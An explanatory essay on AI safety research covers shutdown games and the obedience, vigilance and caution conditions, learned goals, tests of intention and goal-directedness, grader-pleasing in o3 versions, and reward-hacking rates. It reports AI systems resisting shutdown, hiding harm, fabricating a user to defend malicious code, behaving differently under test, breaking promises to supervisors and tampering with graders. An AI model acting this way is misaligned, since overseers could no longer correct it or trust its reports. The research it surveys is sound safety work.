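A system with a long-term objective can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use causal influence diagrams to work out what would keep a person safe from such a system. Their example is a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does ask.

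In his thesis, Carey calls models of this situation shutdown games. They contain the path:

AI's first decision → person's request → AI's second decision → shutdown → person's utility

The first decision covers everything the AI does before the request, including what it tells the person. The second decision is whether to comply. Shutdown is a separate variable because complying may not be enough to achieve it, for instance if the AI has already created other programs that keep running. The utility in this diagram is the person's, and 0 means a neutral outcome.

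Carey and Everitt identify three conditions that together protect the person:

- **Obedience:** the AI would shut down completely whenever the person asked it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off with the AI switched off.
- **Caution:** the person's expected utility if the AI shuts down is at least 0.

If all three hold, the person's expected utility can't be negative. Whenever shutdown would be better for the person, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, the AI's behavior is at least as good for the person as shutdown. So on average the person does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

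Suppose the chatbot is worth 1 to a user who benefits from it and −2 to a user it harms, both kinds of user are equally common, and shutdown is worth 0. (These numbers are invented.) If all three conditions hold, the harmed user switches it off, and the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If any one of them fails, the average can fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5:

- Without obedience, the harmed user asks the chatbot to stop and it carries on in a new window.
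- Without vigilance, the user never asks, because the chatbot has hidden the harm.
- Without caution, the chatbot makes itself indispensable, perhaps by taking sole charge of the user's medication schedule, so that shutdown is now worth −3. The harmed user keeps it on because −2 is better than −3.

The conditions do not rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would leave it running, because the overall result would still be good.

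Vigilance is hard to guarantee because it depends on what the overseer knows. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings and an OpenAI Foundation board member, described several threats to it in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could obscure whether it, a government or a technology company was causing a crisis, which would make it harder for authorities to intervene. He also said that AI systems already change their behaviour when they notice someone is testing them.

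Christiano told the audience that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an example Christiano gave from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. The agent then invented a user of the software to help persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. It was influencing a human decision that stood in its way, although the maintainer was not trying to shut it down.

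Removing the incentive to influence a shutdown request is not enough to meet the three conditions. An earlier proposal, utility indifference, compensates the AI for being switched off, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. But the AI might still create other programs that ignore the request. Causal indifference, a kind of path-specific objective, solves that problem by having the AI prepare for either instruction while ignoring its own influence on which one it receives. It still gives the AI no incentive to keep the person properly informed, so vigilance can fail.

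Carey and Everitt propose making the AI maximise its reward subject to all three conditions. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who knew that function could simply program the AI to maximise it.

### Carey's own assessment

A year later, in his thesis, Carey asked why so few researchers had used incentive concepts in practical experiments. One reason he gave was that the method requires causal knowledge that designers often lack. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, they need to know either how the system models its influence on users or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. The safer system also may not perform as well as the original.

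Shutdown games also show why it matters that the graphical tests don't measure an incentive's strength. Carey found that safety in these games depends on exactly how the AI responds to the instruction, not just whether it responds. An AI whose only optimal policy was to do the opposite of whatever it was told would have a response incentive on the instruction, just as an obedient AI might.

Another problem is that the definitions compare situations that can never both occur. In the click-rate example, a user sees one feed but holds the opinion that the other feed would have produced. Carey notes that data sometimes cannot settle such questions even in principle. This matters little if a missing arrow already rules out the incentive, but measuring its strength will require extra assumptions or definitions that are easier to test.

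He advises starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. For example, if the problem is getting AI systems to explain their decisions, response incentives could help identify which observations would change an optimal agent's decision, but they can't show whether the system can explain itself.

Some later work does start from a problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, which matters for vigilance. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it as it learns more. The designer then doesn't have to draw the arrows, but the model may draw them wrongly or act for reasons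 the diagram leaves out.

### Optimal policies and learned goals

The main outside objection is that a trained network may be far from the optimal policies that Carey's definitions describe, or may have learned a different goal, like the AI in Hubinger's maze example. Researchers have produced the second failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and skilfully went to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in varied places did learn to collect them.

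A diagram of the original training task couldn't have shown which goal the agent would learn, because reaching the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward.

The researcher Alex Turner makes a broader objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward shapes how a network makes decisions without necessarily becoming its goal, so a very capable system trained with rewards may not seek reward, contrary to what many people assume. By his definition, a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose receiving reward over eating a pizza if it could do only one. He later limited the argument to a family of training methods that adjust a network directly towards actions that earned more reward, without building a model of its environment.

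If Turner is right, a diagram with reward as its utility describes the behaviour that training favours, but the trained system may pursue something else.

Richens and Everitt (2024) offer one reply in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that any agent that still does well at a decision task after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of how its data arise, whatever its architecture or training. For example, a sprinkler agent might leave the water off when its rain gauge is wet. If someone fills the gauge by hand in dry weather, and the agent knows this, it will correctly turn the water on only if it has learned that rain, not the gauge, waters the grass. Designers might be able to use an agent's own causal model to analyse and shape its incentives.

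Carey sees limits to this. Real systems can't adapt to every possible change, so they may not have a complete causal model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread across thousands or millions of network weights, making it hard for designers to read or alter. And the theorem covers knowledge of what would happen if something changed, but not the comparisons between incompatible situations that his definitions require.

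The theorem also does not solve the problem of learned goals. As Richens and Everitt note, an agent's causal model can be used to find good policies for any objective, so we cannot infer what a system is pursuing from the fact that it has such a model.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) address that question in *The Reasons that Agents Act* by defining intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason to act as it did. For example, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow without her. The graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive.

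Researchers can apply the definition without knowing an agent's goals by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, the original agent still headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

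Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive, or that the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

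They prove that the behavioural test matches their original definition for agents that respond optimally to every change. The deeper objection is that language models may not come close to doing so.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities. Eight models built towers from up to five simulated blocks, and in some tasks they had to estimate the blocks' heights from imprecise measurements. The researchers also tested the necessary skills separately, which let them predict how well each model would do if it used those skills fully. They then calculated:

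goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

For example, random choices might produce a 15 cm tower, while full use of a model's skills would produce a 17 cm one. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

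These results are evidence against assuming that language models act optimally, but they concern only goals stated in the prompt, so they don't show what other goals a model may have learned. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the simulation's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with analysis of agents' internal representations.

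### Do models learn to please their graders?

Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores their output. A model whose goal is a high score from the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what models believe about the grader.

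They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run to improve its capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

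| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where models could falsify regulatory reports. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader in conflicts over coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed little in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

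The researchers had first checked the method on three models, one each trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most tests, but in three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weaknesses in how they trained that model.

These results are evidence about learned goals, and some of the behavior resembles that of the reward optimizer Turner did not expect training to produce. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model ignored a user's request for an odd number because it had seen that a grader rewarded even ones. But the method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The results also come from intermediate versions of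 o3 without safety training, so they may not hold for the version OpenAI released.

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in how the task is set or graded, is weaker evidence about goals. A model might hard-code the answers to a test because that worked in training, without having any concept of reward. The rates also vary widely:

- *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. The highest rate for any model was 5.3%.
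- *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave models hard coding problems and found that nearly all of them sometimes looked for the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the fix. It did not test OpenAI's GPT models.
- *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites rates of 0.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a variant with further reinforcement learning. It warns against combining rates from different tests.

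The comparison between the DeepSeek models is the most relevant to incentives because it suggests that training with rewards made exploitation more common. The other two also show models attempting exploits that could not work. In *OWE-Bench*, the grader used its own clean copy of the code, so tampering never raised a score. A correct diagram would have no path from tampering to the score, and so would show no incentive to tamper, but some models tampered anyway.

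*Coding or Cheating?* interprets such behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers had leaked, and that persists after the leak is closed. The models may instead have thought the exploit worth trying because they didn't know it would fail. On either explanation, removing an incentive from the environment where people use a system may not stop the behaviour, so developers would also need to remove it from the system's training environments.

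In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that work of this kind, such as fixing reward hacks and building better graders, should help for the next few generations of models. But he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.
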